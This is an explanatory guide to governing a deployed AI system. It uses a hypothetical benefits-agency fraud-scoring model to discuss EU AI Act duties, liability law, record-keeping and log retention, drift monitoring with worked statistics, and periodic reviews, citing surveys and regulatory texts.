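The February failure starts with a new claim form. The agency's software begins sending weekly income instead of the monthly income the model requires, and thousands of claimants look much poorer than they do in their tax records. The agency controls this feed, so the bad input data are mostly its own fault. Article 26(4) requires input data to be relevant and sufficiently representative but does not mention the right units, so it may not be the clearest rule against this error. If the instructions specify monthly income, the agency has more clearly breached its duty to follow them. The developer may bear some responsibility too, because high-risk systems have to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, and a simple check would have caught a three-quarters drop in everybody's income in one month.

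In March, the debt team starts using the fraud scores to decide whom to pursue first, which the instructions do not allow. The agency is responsible for this failure, but it is less clear whether it has also become the provider. The European Commission's draft guidelines distinguish a system's intended purpose, which the developer sets, from foreseeable misuse, which falls outside that purpose. A single caseworker who looks up scores without permission is probably misusing the system. A formal decision to send the scores to the debt team every week looks much more like a new purpose, and could make the agency responsible for a new conformity assessment. The developer should still have considered misuse that it could reasonably foresee, and perhaps warned against this use.

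In April, the supplier replaces the model without telling anyone. The agency keeps its old cut-off, but the new model gives higher scores and flags 1,200 claims instead of 800. Of these, 320 are improper. Recall has risen from 75% to 80%, so the supplier could accurately call the update an improvement. But precision has fallen from 37.5% to about 27%, and 880 people with proper claims now face a fraud check instead of 500. The supplier is responsible for the update and needs a new conformity assessment if it was a substantial modification. If the contract required notice, the supplier has also breached it. The agency is itself at fault if nobody there asks why the number of flags has risen by half.

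### What liability law adds

Claimants must seek compensation under liability law, because the AI Act's fines do not compensate them. Liability law divides responsibility between developers and deployers differently from the Act.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing as a defence that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. An insurer that wrongly refused a claim because a model flagged it could therefore not escape liability by arguing that the model acted autonomously. It could still argue that something else caused the loss, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that the developer was partly at fault. AB 316 does not create a new right to sue.

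The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for harm from a defect even if the manufacturer was not careless. A manufacturer that controls a product's updates remains liable for defects they introduce, which would cover a change like the one in April. A deployer is not normally liable under the Directive, but it can become so if it substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and puts it back into use, much as an organisation that alters a system can take over the developer's responsibilities under Article 25.

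The Directive would still do little for most of the agency's claimants. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. A family that waited two months for its money would usually have to rely on national law, and so would the people in shared housing. The Commission had proposed a separate directive to make claims over faulty conduct involving AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

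Neither AB 316 nor the Directive makes an accountable owner personally liable just for holding the role, but the owner's work may still determine how well the organisation can defend itself. If a claimant sues the developer over a harmful score, the developer may blame the agency's data. The agency will struggle to reply unless it can show which version of the model produced the score and from what information.

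## The records an owner must keep

When somebody challenges a decision, the owner has to work out what happened from the records the agency made at the time, because nobody will remember one flagged claim among 800 a month. The table lists seven kinds of record, what each can prove and who is likely to need it.

| Record | What it can prove | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Register entry | The agency knew about the use, rated its risk and gave it an owner | Senior managers, auditors |
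| Impact assessment | Which harms the agency foresaw and what it planned to do about them | Whoever approves the use; later, investigators |
| Supplier's instructions | What the system is for and what data it needs | Technical staff; lawyers in a dispute with the supplier |
| Change history | Which model version, cut-off and data feed were in use on a given day | The owner, when the figures shift |
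| Logs | What went into the system, what came out, and when | Technical staff, regulators |
| Review decisions | Who examined a case, when, and what they decided | Appeals staff, claimants |
| Reasons for overrides | Why a reviewer rejected an output | The owner; the developer, when it retrains the model |

The reasons for overrides are the easiest records to neglect. An override is a reviewer's decision to reject or change the system's output, as when a caseworker pays a claim that the model flagged. Writing a sentence about each of 500 mistaken flags a month takes time, and ticking a box marked "paid" is quicker. But in the January failure, 200 of those 500 flags concerned people in shared housing. If caseworkers had written "unrelated people at the same address" for each one, a month's notes would have revealed the pattern.

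The agency has to produce most of these records itself, because a supplier can document how it tested a model but has no way of knowing what a caseworker did with a score. Sharma's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes readiness assessments at about a dozen organisations. Their compliance teams usually could not have produced a record of how they used each high-risk system within a week, because they assumed that the supplier's documents covered it. The mistake is easy to make, though a dozen organisations assessed by one adviser are not a representative sample.

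### Australia's register

Organisations often do not know which AI systems they have. Sharma reports that people first name the obvious three or four, and then the HR team mentions a screening tool it is piloting. A register is meant to prevent this. Under the Australian Government's accountability standard, every entry must include at least:

- the name of the use, a reference number, and a description of what the AI does and why, with the product's name if there is one;
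- the type of AI, the domain and the usage pattern;
- the lifecycle stage (Discover, Operate or Retire), and how far the agency has applied the government's technical standard for AI;
- the accountable use case owner's name and email address;
- the criteria that brought the use within the policy;
- the inherent risk rating and the residual one, which covers the risk that remains after safeguards;
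- the date of the last update to the impact assessment, if there is one.

If the inherent risk is high, the entry must also include the dates of the last and next reviews. Agencies must share the register with the DTA every six months from when they create it.

The inherent and residual risk ratings are most useful when read together. If the fraud model has a high inherent rating but a low residual one because caseworkers check every flag, the low rating depends on how well those checks work. The owner should lower the residual rating only with evidence that the checks catch mistakes.

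The minimum fields omit the model version, the cut-off, the location of the logs and how long the agency keeps them. An investigator can use the register to find the right person, but will need other records to learn why the agency stopped a particular payment.

### The AI Act's rule on logs

Article 26(6) of the AI Act, as reproduced by the AI Act Service Desk, requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs that the system generates automatically, as far as they control those logs. Deployers must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months. Other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, can change this period. Banks and other institutions under EU financial governance rules must keep the logs with the documents those rules already require.

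Six months is only the minimum, though many organisations will probably treat it as the full requirement. For a system that helps to decide benefits, six months is hard to defend as appropriate if claimants can still challenge a decision after eight.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, to the developer's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's own monitoring. It lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. That list includes the identity of the people who verified the result, which would be just as useful to record for a benefits decision.

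Technical standards may eventually fill the gap. But according to Mahale (2026), *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, the Commission's specification for a logging standard is 32 words long and only refers the drafters back to Article 12. An international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, goes further. *EU AI Act* (2025), from the German engineering association VDE, says the draft would have systems log human interventions as well as routine operation and automated checks, though without a fixed format. The draft went to its final ballot in August 2026.

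For now, engineers decide what to log, usually with debugging and cost in mind. A model essay in ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness* notes that they may reasonably log only one request in 100. A contested claim would then have a 99% chance of having no log entry. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that set up logging partly to meet Article 12. Its staff could trace each call to the language model, but the logs identified only the customer organisation, not the individual user, so a customer could not have used them to find out which of its employees had checked an output.

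Article 26(6) also covers only automatic logs, not a caseworker's written reasons or the agency's note that it moved the cut-off. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* proposes a logging format that would also record who had authority at each stage, when oversight took place and who made the final decision. The paper illustrates the format with an invented hiring process and one public legal case, so it is unclear how much work it would be for a busy office.

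### A flag contested eight months later

Suppose the benefits agency flags a claim on 12 February, while its software is sending weekly income to a model that expects monthly income. The claimant earns €360 a week, or €1,560 a month. The model receives 360 and the tax record shows 1,560, so the claimant appears to be hiding most of their pay. A caseworker sees the same mismatch on the screen and stops the payment. The claimant contests the decision on 12 October, after the supplier has replaced the model.

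If the agency deletes logs after six months, it deleted this claim's entry in August. The table shows what the owner needs, and what the agency would lose under that policy or if a supplier refused to help.

| Item | Usual place | Lost after six months? | Lost if the supplier refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim form and tax record | Case file | No | No |
| Figures the model received | Log | Yes | If only the supplier has the log |
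| Score and time of the flag | Log | Yes | If only the supplier has the log |
| Model version | Agency's change history | No | No |
| Cut-off on 12 February | Agency's change history | No | No |
| Change to the income feed | Agency's change history | No | No |
| Instructions in force in February | Agency's files | No | No, if the agency saved a copy |
| The February model, to run again | Supplier | No | Yes |
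| Training data and test results | Supplier | No | Yes |
| Caseworker's name, decision and reasons | Case file | No, unless they are only in the log | No |

Even without the log, the owner can reconstruct much of what happened. The change history shows that the feed was sending weekly figures in February, and the claim form shows €360 a week, so the model almost certainly received the wrong number. The caseworker's note, "income does not match tax record", shows that the same error misled the caseworker too. This evidence should be enough to reopen the case.

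The existence of the error does not prove that it caused the flag, since the claim might have scored above the cut-off anyway. To test this, someone would have to run the February model twice, once with 360 and once with 1,560, keeping every other input the same. If only the run with 360 gives a score above the cut-off, the error caused the flag. The test needs both the full set of inputs and the February model, so either the six-month policy or the supplier's refusal alone prevents it.

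Systems that work in several steps need even more detailed logs. Mahale built an artificial four-step chain and compared two ways of measuring how much each step mattered. Rerunning the later steps with new random numbers gave a step with no influence exactly the same result as the step that mattered most. Reusing the original random numbers distinguished the two steps in about nine out of ten runs, but this works only if the system recorded those numbers. Mahale did not test this on a real system.

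The agency's legal duty to explain itself is lighter than this. The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer when a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. In Mahale's reading, it need not cover how the system produced its output. The agency could therefore reply that its model had flagged the claim and a caseworker had stopped the payment because the claimant's income did not match the tax record. That reply would be accurate and might well satisfy Article 86, but it would leave the mistake undiscovered.

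Mahale dates this right from 2 August 2026, about sixteen months before the logging duties begin. The right may not cover the agency's model yet. The European Union's amending regulation gives public authorities until 2030 for older systems, and because that rule refers to the whole Act, the agency could argue that it postpones Article 86 too. The claimant could probably still appeal under national benefits law, and the owner would need the same facts for that appeal.

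In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, an article from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, Jankov and Piernot (2026) argue that the organisation with the duty to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Models, data sources, business rules and human choices all contribute to the decision, and different companies may control them. Businesses that connect to an outside AI service often log its inputs and outputs, but not the model version, configuration or thresholds behind a particular result.

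The February claim partly supports this. The agency has to answer the claimant, but only the supplier has the old model and the training data. However, the agency held the cut-off and the feed history all along, and if it held the log, it chose to delete it. Better contract terms, such as a promise to keep each retired version for as long as claimants can appeal, would help with the records the supplier holds.

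The agency could deal with its own part by keeping the log entries for flagged claims longer, until a few months after the time for appeals has passed. These are 800 of every 10,000 entries. Keeping a random sample of the rest would help estimate recall. Data protection law discourages keeping personal data longer than necessary, so the owner should write down why the agency needs this period. Someone should also practise retrieving an old entry. Sharma found that organisations with retention policies often could not show that those policies covered their AI systems, or that anyone knew how to retrieve the logs.

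### What Australian agencies publish

The best evidence on the quality of official AI paperwork comes from Australia, where the 2024 policy required most federal agencies to publish, by February 2025, a statement on how they use AI. For *AI Transparency in Practice*, Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026) looked for these statements about six months after the deadline. They first ran automated web searches of the kind a technically skilled member of the public might try, then searched the websites of individual public bodies by program and by hand, and compared their results with a list from the DTA. They found 110 statements, some of them voluntary.

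The DTA listed 92 bodies as bound by the policy and, as the researchers understood it, considered all of them compliant. The researchers found no statement for 30 other bodies that might be bound. They found neither a website nor a statement for one agency on the DTA's list. The government's directory records that agency as having ceased operations in 2014.

| Finding | Statements, out of 110 |
|---|---|
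| Agency reports that it does not use AI | 14 |
| Unclear whether the agency uses AI | 5 |
| No mention of an accountable official | 11 (8 from agencies using AI) |
| Official mentioned, but no role or contact details | 7 |
| Repeats or paraphrases the standard's wording on public impact | 19 |
| Does not address human oversight | 14 (7 from agencies using AI) |

The 19 statements that echo the standard are examples of what Weatherall and colleagues call "literal compliance". The Treasury, for instance, states that it does not use AI in ways the public may "directly interact with or be significantly impacted by without human intervention". This could mean that the public never deals with the AI, that its effects are small, or that its effects are large but a person checks the output. The researchers blame the standard, which combines separate questions in one sentence. Some agencies did much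 better. IP Australia, which handles patents and trade marks, described a fully automated trade mark checker and how the public uses it.

One member of the team coded all the statements, so another reader might have classified some of the vaguer ones differently. The study also covers only what agencies publish. Very few statements describe how the agency monitors its AI, but some agencies may monitor it well and not mention it. Outsiders will not be able to find this out from the new registers, because the current policy does not require agencies to describe the registers in their statements. US federal agencies, by contrast, publish inventories of their AI uses.

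### Checking records against the system

These results support the common objection that record-keeping replaces scrutiny. Staff who have to complete a register entry, an assessment and a review form may come to see completing them as the job. Their managers may then take a full file as proof that the system works. Filling in forms also takes time that caseworkers could spend opening claims.

The objection is strongest for records that nobody ever compares with anything else. At the benefits agency, the owner can check several of them against the running system:

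- If the agency processed 10,000 claims last month, the log should have 10,000 entries, unless the system logs only a sample.
- In a day's log, every claim above the recorded cut-off should have a flag, and no claim below it should.
- If a fixed set of old claims suddenly gets new scores and the change history has no new entry, the history is incomplete.
- The figures in twenty log entries should match the claim forms, units included. This check would have caught the February error within days.
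- A system that the register lists under "Retire" should no longer be producing scores.

An outside assessor can verify more if the developer keeps old versions of the system. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) includes version control among its methods for verifying records because it makes earlier states of a system reproducible.

Other records are harder to test. The owner can compare an impact assessment's forecasts with results, for example by counting flags for people in shared housing, but cannot check this way whether the agency was right to accept a given risk. A review record may show who approved a decision and when, but not whether they read the file. Checking that requires a second person to review some of the cases without seeing the first decision. The hardest record to test is the supplier's description of its training data, which the agency must take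 largely on trust unless the contract lets an independent tester see the data.

If the owner's staff have only one spare day a month, they should spend it comparing log entries with claim forms rather than improving the wording of the impact assessment.

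## Monitoring a system in use

Comparing log entries with claim forms shows whether the benefits agency's records are accurate. To find out whether the model still works, the owner has to track its behaviour in those records from month to month. Each of the four failures at the agency would have shown up in at least one of six monthly checks.

| What the owner watches | Check at the agency | What it would have caught |
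|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Compare incomes, ages and household types with those at launch | February: weekly incomes in place of monthly ones |
| Outputs | Count the flags and plot the scores | April: 1,200 flags where there had been 800 |
| Accuracy | Compare flags with the results of fraud checks | April: the drop in precision |
| Errors by group | Work out what share of proper claims the model flags in each group | January: people in shared housing |
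| Complaints and appeals | Sort them by cause | February: claimants disputing the income figure |
| Use | List the teams that open or receive the scores | March: the debt team |

The table leaves out service failures and attacks. Rao and colleagues include them in monitoring, but an owner would normally leave them to IT and security staff.

Inputs and outputs are available the same day, so they give the earliest warning. A simple count of flagged claims would have made the April update obvious. If the model normally flags 8% of 10,000 unrelated claims a month, the total will usually vary by chance between about 745 and 855.

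The owner should write down the normal range for each figure before looking at the results. Gaube and colleagues define monitoring as observation against benchmarks, such as thresholds chosen in advance. An owner who picks the threshold afterwards can nearly always find one that the model passes. The range must also allow for ordinary variation. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of hospital AI, cites a COVID-19 diagnostic model that ranked a random patient with the disease above one without it about 70% of the time. Over 19 weeks of use, that figure ranged from 66% to 74%, so someone who saw only the lowest results might have reported a decline.

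### Data drift and concept drift

Data drift is a change in the inputs. If a factory closes and its former workers apply for benefits, the agency receives more claims from people with recent full-time pay. The model may have been trained on few such claims, but the correct answer for a given set of facts stays the same.

Concept drift is a change in the link between a model's inputs and the correct answer. Suppose a new law lets claimants keep the rent they get from a lodger. A claim that was improper before the law is now proper, although every figure on the form is the same. The model still flags the claim because it learned the old rule.

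A common measure of data drift is the population stability index, which lenders have long used to check credit scores. The owner divides a variable into bins and finds the share of claims in each bin at launch (e, for expected) and this month (a, for actual). The index is the sum over all bins of (a − e) × ln(a/e), where ln is the natural logarithm. In this invented example, poorer people have begun to make more of the claims:

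| Monthly income | At launch (e) | This month (a) | (a − e) × ln(a/e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €1,000 | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| €1,000 to €1,999 | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| €2,000 to €2,999 | 30% | 22% | 0.025 |
| €3,000 or more | 10% | 8% | 0.004 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.070 |

No term can be negative, so a rise in one bin cannot cancel a fall in another. By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a change worth checking, and anything higher means a major shift. The total of 0.070 would count as little change.

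The February error would not. If weekly figures put 98% of incomes in the lowest bin and the other 2% in the next, the top two bins are empty and the index can't be calculated, because zero has no logarithm. Merging the top three bins solves this and gives an index of about 4.1.

The index is much worse at spotting changes in a small but important bin. In April the flagged share of claims rose from 8% to 12%, so 400 more people a month face a fraud check. With one bin for flagged claims and another for the rest, the index is only 0.018, which counts as stable under the rule of thumb.

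The thresholds also suit large numbers of claims better than small ones. With ten bins, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.09 for 100 claims a month, compared with about 0.001 for 10,000. The index cannot detect pure concept drift. After the lodger law, it could be zero for every variable while the model wrongly flagged thousands of people.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

To detect concept drift, the owner usually needs to know which claims were actually improper. That takes time, and the cases that close first may not be typical. Suppose caseworkers have finished 500 of February's 800 checks by the end of March and found 150 improper claims, so precision so far is 30%. The remaining 300 cases take longer because they involve hidden jobs or false addresses, and 150 of them turn out to be improper, which brings the final figure to the usual 37.5%. An owner who compared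 the early figure with last year's final one would wrongly conclude that precision had fallen. It is fairer to compare each month's claims at the same age, such as eight weeks after they were flagged.

A harder problem is that the agency finds out whether a claim was improper only if it investigates the claim. Suppose a new kind of fraud appears that the model does not detect, and the number of improper claims it misses doubles from 100 to 200 a month. The model still flags 800 claims, of which 300 are improper, so precision stays at 37.5%. Recall falls from 75% to 60%, but the results of the fraud checks do not show the drop. Retraining the model on those results would not help, since they contain no examples of the new fraud.

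### Checking a random sample of unflagged claims

The remedy is to investigate a random sample of the claims that the model did not flag. In a normal month, 100 of the 9,200 unflagged claims are improper. Checking 300 should find about 3.3 of them on average, or about 6.5 if the number of improper claims the model misses doubles.

The actual number will vary, so the owner needs a threshold for raising an alarm. Under the Poisson distribution, a standard approximation for counts of rare events, an alarm set at seven or more improper claims will go off in about 5% of normal months and about 48% of months in which misses have doubled. If the doubling persists, the chance of at least one alarm within three months is about 86%.

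A larger sample does better:

| Files checked | Expected finds, normal | Expected finds, misses doubled | Alarm at | False alarms | Catches the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3.3 | 6.5 | 7 | 5% | 48% |
| 600 | 6.5 | 13.0 | 11 | 7% | 75% |
| 600 | 6.5 | 13.0 | 12 | 3% | 65% |
| 900 | 9.8 | 19.6 | 16 | 4% | 82% |

Caseworkers already examine 800 flagged claims, so checking another 900 files would more than double their workload. The agency could instead pool two monthly samples of 300 files each. If the misses doubled before the first of those months, the pooled files would give the same odds of detecting the increase as a single sample of 600.

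Pooling two months of counts is only slightly better than checking each month separately. Two separate monthly checks with an alarm at seven have a 73% chance of catching the doubling at least once and a 9% chance of at least one false alarm. Pooling them with an alarm at 11 raises the chance of catching the doubling to 75% and lowers the chance of a false alarm to 7%. The owner might reasonably keep the monthly alarm, which can sound sooner, and use the pooled count as an additional check.

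False alarms add up when an owner watches many figures. Twenty figures that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm each month will produce one a month on average, and staff who keep finding nothing wrong may stop looking. It is better to have a few alarms that somebody will investigate and to keep the other figures on a chart for reference.

Caseworkers should not know which files come from the random sample. If they do, they may skim those files, and the agency will undercount its misses. The Department for Work and Pensions avoids this by hiding its control group from staff. Random checks put some honest claimants through extra scrutiny, so the agency should start with checks that need no effort from them, such as a search of tax records, and keep paying them in the meantime.

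### Errors by group, complaints and unapproved uses

The January gap in mistaken flags between people in shared housing and everyone else was easy to see because about 1,000 people in shared housing claim each month. A group that makes 100 claims a month would normally have about five mistaken flags, but could easily have one or nine by chance. The owner should combine several months of data before drawing conclusions about a group that small.

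Missed fraud is much harder to compare between groups. If recall is the same for everyone, about 25 of the 300 sampled files will come from shared housing, and in roughly seven months out of ten none of those will be improper. The agency would need a separate, larger sample from that group to learn anything useful. It may also lack the data to identify some groups, such as ethnic minorities, and may need legal advice before collecting it.

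Complaints can reveal problems that no one thought to measure, but a system with few complaints may still make many errors. Rao and colleagues report that people may not complain if it is too much trouble or if they do not know they can, and that one workshop participant expected only unhappy users to answer automatic feedback surveys. A claimant who never learns that a model flagged the claim is unlikely to complain about the model. Appeals are more informative when the owner tracks the share that succeed. If 10% of appeals against stopped payments usually succeed and that share rises to 25%, something has probably changed, even if the number of appeals is the same.

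To find unapproved uses, the owner can compare the list of people and software with access to the scores against the approved purpose. A new weekly export to the debt team, for example, would stand out. This check misses scores copied by hand, so the owner should also occasionally ask the teams how they use the scores. The Federal Reserve warns in SR 26-2 that use beyond a model's intended purpose adds uncertainty and risk, and advises banks to consider analyzing the new use further and to review their existing controls.

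### What the AI Act and the US bank regulators ask for

The AI Act gives the developer of a high-risk system the larger monitoring duty. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, the developer must actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the developer must also study how the system interacts with other AI systems, which might catch a problem like the mismatched hospital risk scores in Schnurr's example. The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks, and the developer must set out a plan for it in the technical documentation. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template, only three months before the duties begin for stand-alone high-risk systems.

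Under Article 26(5) of the AI Act, as reproduced by the AI Act Service Desk, deployers must monitor the system based on the developer's instructions and inform the developer where relevant. If they have reason to think the system may present a risk as the Act defines it, they must also suspend it and notify the authorities. Banks and other financial institutions under EU governance rules meet the monitoring duty by complying with those rules.

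Article 72 covers data that deployers "may" provide, but it does not expressly oblige them to send any. Yet only the benefits agency knows which flagged claims were improper, while the developer can see whether other customers have the same trouble. If precision falls at one agency, the cause is probably local, such as a faulty data feed, but a fall at ten agencies in the same week suggests a fault in the model. The contract should therefore settle which figures each side sends the other and how often. Neither side's monitoring duty expressly requires anyone to check unflagged claims, so the owner will probably have to insist on the random sample.

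The Federal Reserve's SR 26-2 uses "outcomes analysis" to mean comparing a model's outputs with what actually happened, for instance by back-testing, which runs the model on past cases with known results. If errors keep falling outside the bank's own thresholds, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. "Ongoing monitoring" means checking whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients or market conditions change. A good plan may include procedures for responding to problems and regular reassessment of the model's known limits.

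The guidance leaves the thresholds and the frequency of reports to each bank. It suggests that even when a bank considers a model immaterial, it should watch for conditions that would make the model matter more. This advice would suit a score that began as a minor aid to caseworkers and now determines who gets a fraud check.

### How organisations monitor in practice

Most evidence on monitoring in practice comes from surveys. Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 91 people who work with machine learning. They recruited 63 mainly through LinkedIn messages and the other 28 through a paid survey site. Of the 91, 77% reported monitoring their systems in production. Automated monitoring was the most common method (47% of all respondents), followed by manual checks (19%) and reliance on user feedback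 (9%). About 40% needed at least three days to find and fix a problem. Respondents complained of false alarms and the work of choosing metrics and setting thresholds.

The 77% may well overstate how many deployed systems are monitored. Naveed and colleagues mention an earlier survey of 188 practitioners, which found that most models in production had no monitoring. Both results can be true, because a practitioner who monitors one model out of five still counts as monitoring. Also, many of the 91 were engineers or software developers, who may know little about what happens at the customer's end.

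Hospitals provide a larger sample and are closer to the deployer's position. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed a survey that 2,253 US hospitals answered in 2024, a response rate of 51%. Of these hospitals, 71% used predictive AI built into their patient record software. Among hospitals using predictive AI, 79% monitored or evaluated at least some of their models after launch, but only 58% did so for all or most.

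Another 18% answered "don't know", so only about 3% reported no monitoring. The survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT, and a clinical department may have been monitoring a model without telling that person. But a hospital with a register and named owners should be able to answer the question. Three quarters of the hospitals said that several bodies or posts were accountable for evaluating predictive AI, most often a special committee. Chang and colleagues compare this to the layers of control in banking, but sharing a role can also mean that nobody does the monitoring.

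Hospitals do not seem to be waiting for good monitoring before they adopt newer tools. In *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) used the same survey and found that 31.5% of hospitals already had generative AI in their record software. Among hospitals that used predictive models, 40% of those that monitored most or all of their models had also adopted generative AI, compared with 39% of those that monitored fewer or none. About 23% of the hospitals using both kinds of AI did not check most of their predictive models for accuracy or bias, or monitor them after launch (calculated from the paper's figures). The hospitals reported their own practices, and a "yes" could mean anything from a daily chart to one meeting a year.

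Ten participants interviewed for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* were not yet monitoring AI, because many of their projects were still in early validation. A fairly common method was to go back and compare the AI's results with radiologists' reports by hand. This is simple, but if the radiologist saw the AI's result before writing the report, the two may agree because the AI influenced the radiologist. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, which simulated two sites with four readers each, tracked inputs, predictions and agreement between readers and AI, without continually establishing the correct diagnosis. This saves a great deal of labour, but any measure of agreement has the same weakness.

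There is much less evidence on whether monitoring works. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, 78 of which presented a monitoring method or tool. Of those 78, 45 had no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine reported an evaluation in live use. None of the sources covered a whole system, from incoming data to the decision somebody makes with the output. Detection was largely automated, but people still did much of the work of setting up monitors, investigating problems and responding to them. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of medical AI, also found few strong studies of live monitoring, mostly in rich countries and weighted towards radiology. An owner who buys a monitoring tool should therefore test it first, for example by feeding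 it a month of weekly incomes and seeing how long it takes to raise an alarm.

NIST's work helps explain why practice is so uneven. The workshops that Rao and colleagues drew on had 33 participants from federal agencies, 26 invited outside experts and 157 people at a larger event. Participants said it was often unclear what to monitor and how, and they repeatedly asked who should do it. Naming an accountable owner is one answer to the question of who, but participants also asked how to divide the work between developers, deployers and outside testers.

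### Language models

Suppose the benefits agency adds a chatbot that answers claimants' questions about the rules. The agency has no list of correct answers to compare with the chatbot's output, because a right answer can be worded in different ways and a fluent answer can contain a wrong figure that costs a family money. In the 2025 survey, practitioners reported that they often monitored generative AI by hand because they could not find suitable tools. Naveed and colleagues found that the evidence on monitoring generative AI came mostly from industry publications and vendors' own claims.

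The owner can start by defining a bad answer, which for this chatbot might be one that misstates a rule, invents a deadline or discourages someone from making a valid claim. Two members of staff could then separately mark a random sample of conversations and discuss any disagreements. If 3% of answers are normally bad, a sample of 300 should contain about nine. An alarm set at 15 would go off in about 4% of months when the rate is normal and about 79% of months when it has doubled. The same number of files works far better here than in the fraud check because bad answers are more common than missed fraud.

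Many chatbots first search a set of documents and then write an answer from what they find, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The owner should check the two steps separately, as Naveed and colleagues recommend. A wrong answer alone doesn't show which step failed. If the search returned last year's benefit rates, the agency needs to fix its document store. If the search returned the right page but the model's answer misstated it, the supplier or the agency's technical staff need to look at the model or its instructions.

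Staff cannot read every conversation, so some organisations have another language model grade the answers. Its mistakes can inflate the count of bad answers and hide how much that count has grown. Suppose the chatbot gives 10,000 answers a month, of which 300 are bad, and the grading model catches 80% of the bad ones but also marks down 5% of the good ones. It will mark down 725 answers, 485 of them good. If the true number of bad answers doubles to 600, the number marked down rises by only 31%, to 950, so an owner who waited for that number to double would miss the change.

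If the supplier updates the grading model, the reported error rate may change even though the chatbot is the same. The sample that staff mark by hand shows which of the two has changed, so the owner should keep up the hand marking even after the automatic grading seems reliable. Staff should also have the new version regrade some old conversations before relying on it.

Input changes are harder to measure in free text, because it has no ready-made categories such as income bands. The agency can sort questions by topic and calculate the stability index from each topic's share of the total. A sudden rise in questions about lodgers might be the first sign that the law has changed and the chatbot's documents are out of date. Conversations may also contain medical or family details that claimants would not expect a monitoring team to read, so staff should remove names where they can and limit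 who sees the full text.

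## Periodic risk reviews and the decision to stop

A month of normal figures shows that the benefits agency's fraud model works as it did at launch. The agency also needs periodic reviews to decide whether it should still be using the model. Suppose the model still flags 800 claims a month, of which 300 are improper, and no alarm has gone off. Meanwhile, the tax authority has begun to share payroll records every month. A simple comparison of those records with the pay that claimants declare would flag 320 claims, of which 270 are improper.

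If the agency replaced the model with this comparison, it would miss 30 more improper claims a month but make 480 fewer fraud checks. At €60 a check and €700 for each missed claim, it would save €28,800 on checks and lose €21,000 on missed claims. The change would also spare 450 people with proper claims a fraud check. Monitoring would not reveal any of this, because nothing is wrong with the model. The result depends on the estimates. If a missed claim cost more than €960, keeping the model would be cheaper for the agency, but those 450 people would still face fraud checks.

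### What a review reopens

| Subject | Question at the benefits agency |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Do staff still use the scores only to choose claims for checking? |
| Affected groups | Who gets the mistaken flags now, and who has started claiming since launch? |
| Benefits | How much money does the model save after the cost of the checks? |
| Alternatives | Would payroll records, random checks or a clearer form do as well? |
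| Residual risk | Do caseworkers still catch the model's mistakes? |
| The owner's resources | Does the owner still have the staff, money and access that the launch plan assumed? |

Owners can easily forget that a low residual risk rating based on caseworkers' checks assumes there are enough caseworkers. Ten people who each handle 80 flags a month can check all 800, but if cuts leave only seven, 240 flags a month go unchecked or get a hurried look. Will reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (2026) that an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts. An owner in that position has to find more staff, raise the cut-off for flagging cases or stop using the model, and should not leave the old rating in the register.

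A review can end in one of five ways:

- Continue: the owner signs again and sets the next review date.
- Restrict: the agency keeps the model only for suspected false addresses, which payroll records would not reveal.
- Repair: the developer retrains the model on claims that staff picked at random, to remove the inspectors' old habits.
- Suspend: the agency stops using the scores until a repaired model passes its tests.
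- Retire: the payroll comparison replaces the model for good.

Whether to suspend a model during repairs depends mostly on what happens to people in the meantime. If a flag only means that a caseworker reads a file, the agency could reasonably keep the model running while the developer fixes its bias against people in shared housing. If a flag stops the payment, 200 of those people would wrongly lose their payments each month during the repair, and the agency should suspend the model. In an emergency, the owner cannot wait for a review.

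A deployed AI system usually keeps running unless somebody decides to stop it. If its approval expires on a fixed date, somebody has to sign to keep it in use.

### Fixed dates and triggers

An owner can review a system's risks at regular intervals or after an event such as a model update, a new use, an incident or a change in the law. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, requires US agencies to plan for reassessing high-impact systems after a "significant modification". It defines this as a change to the system, or to the conditions in which people use it, that alters its impact enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documents misleading.

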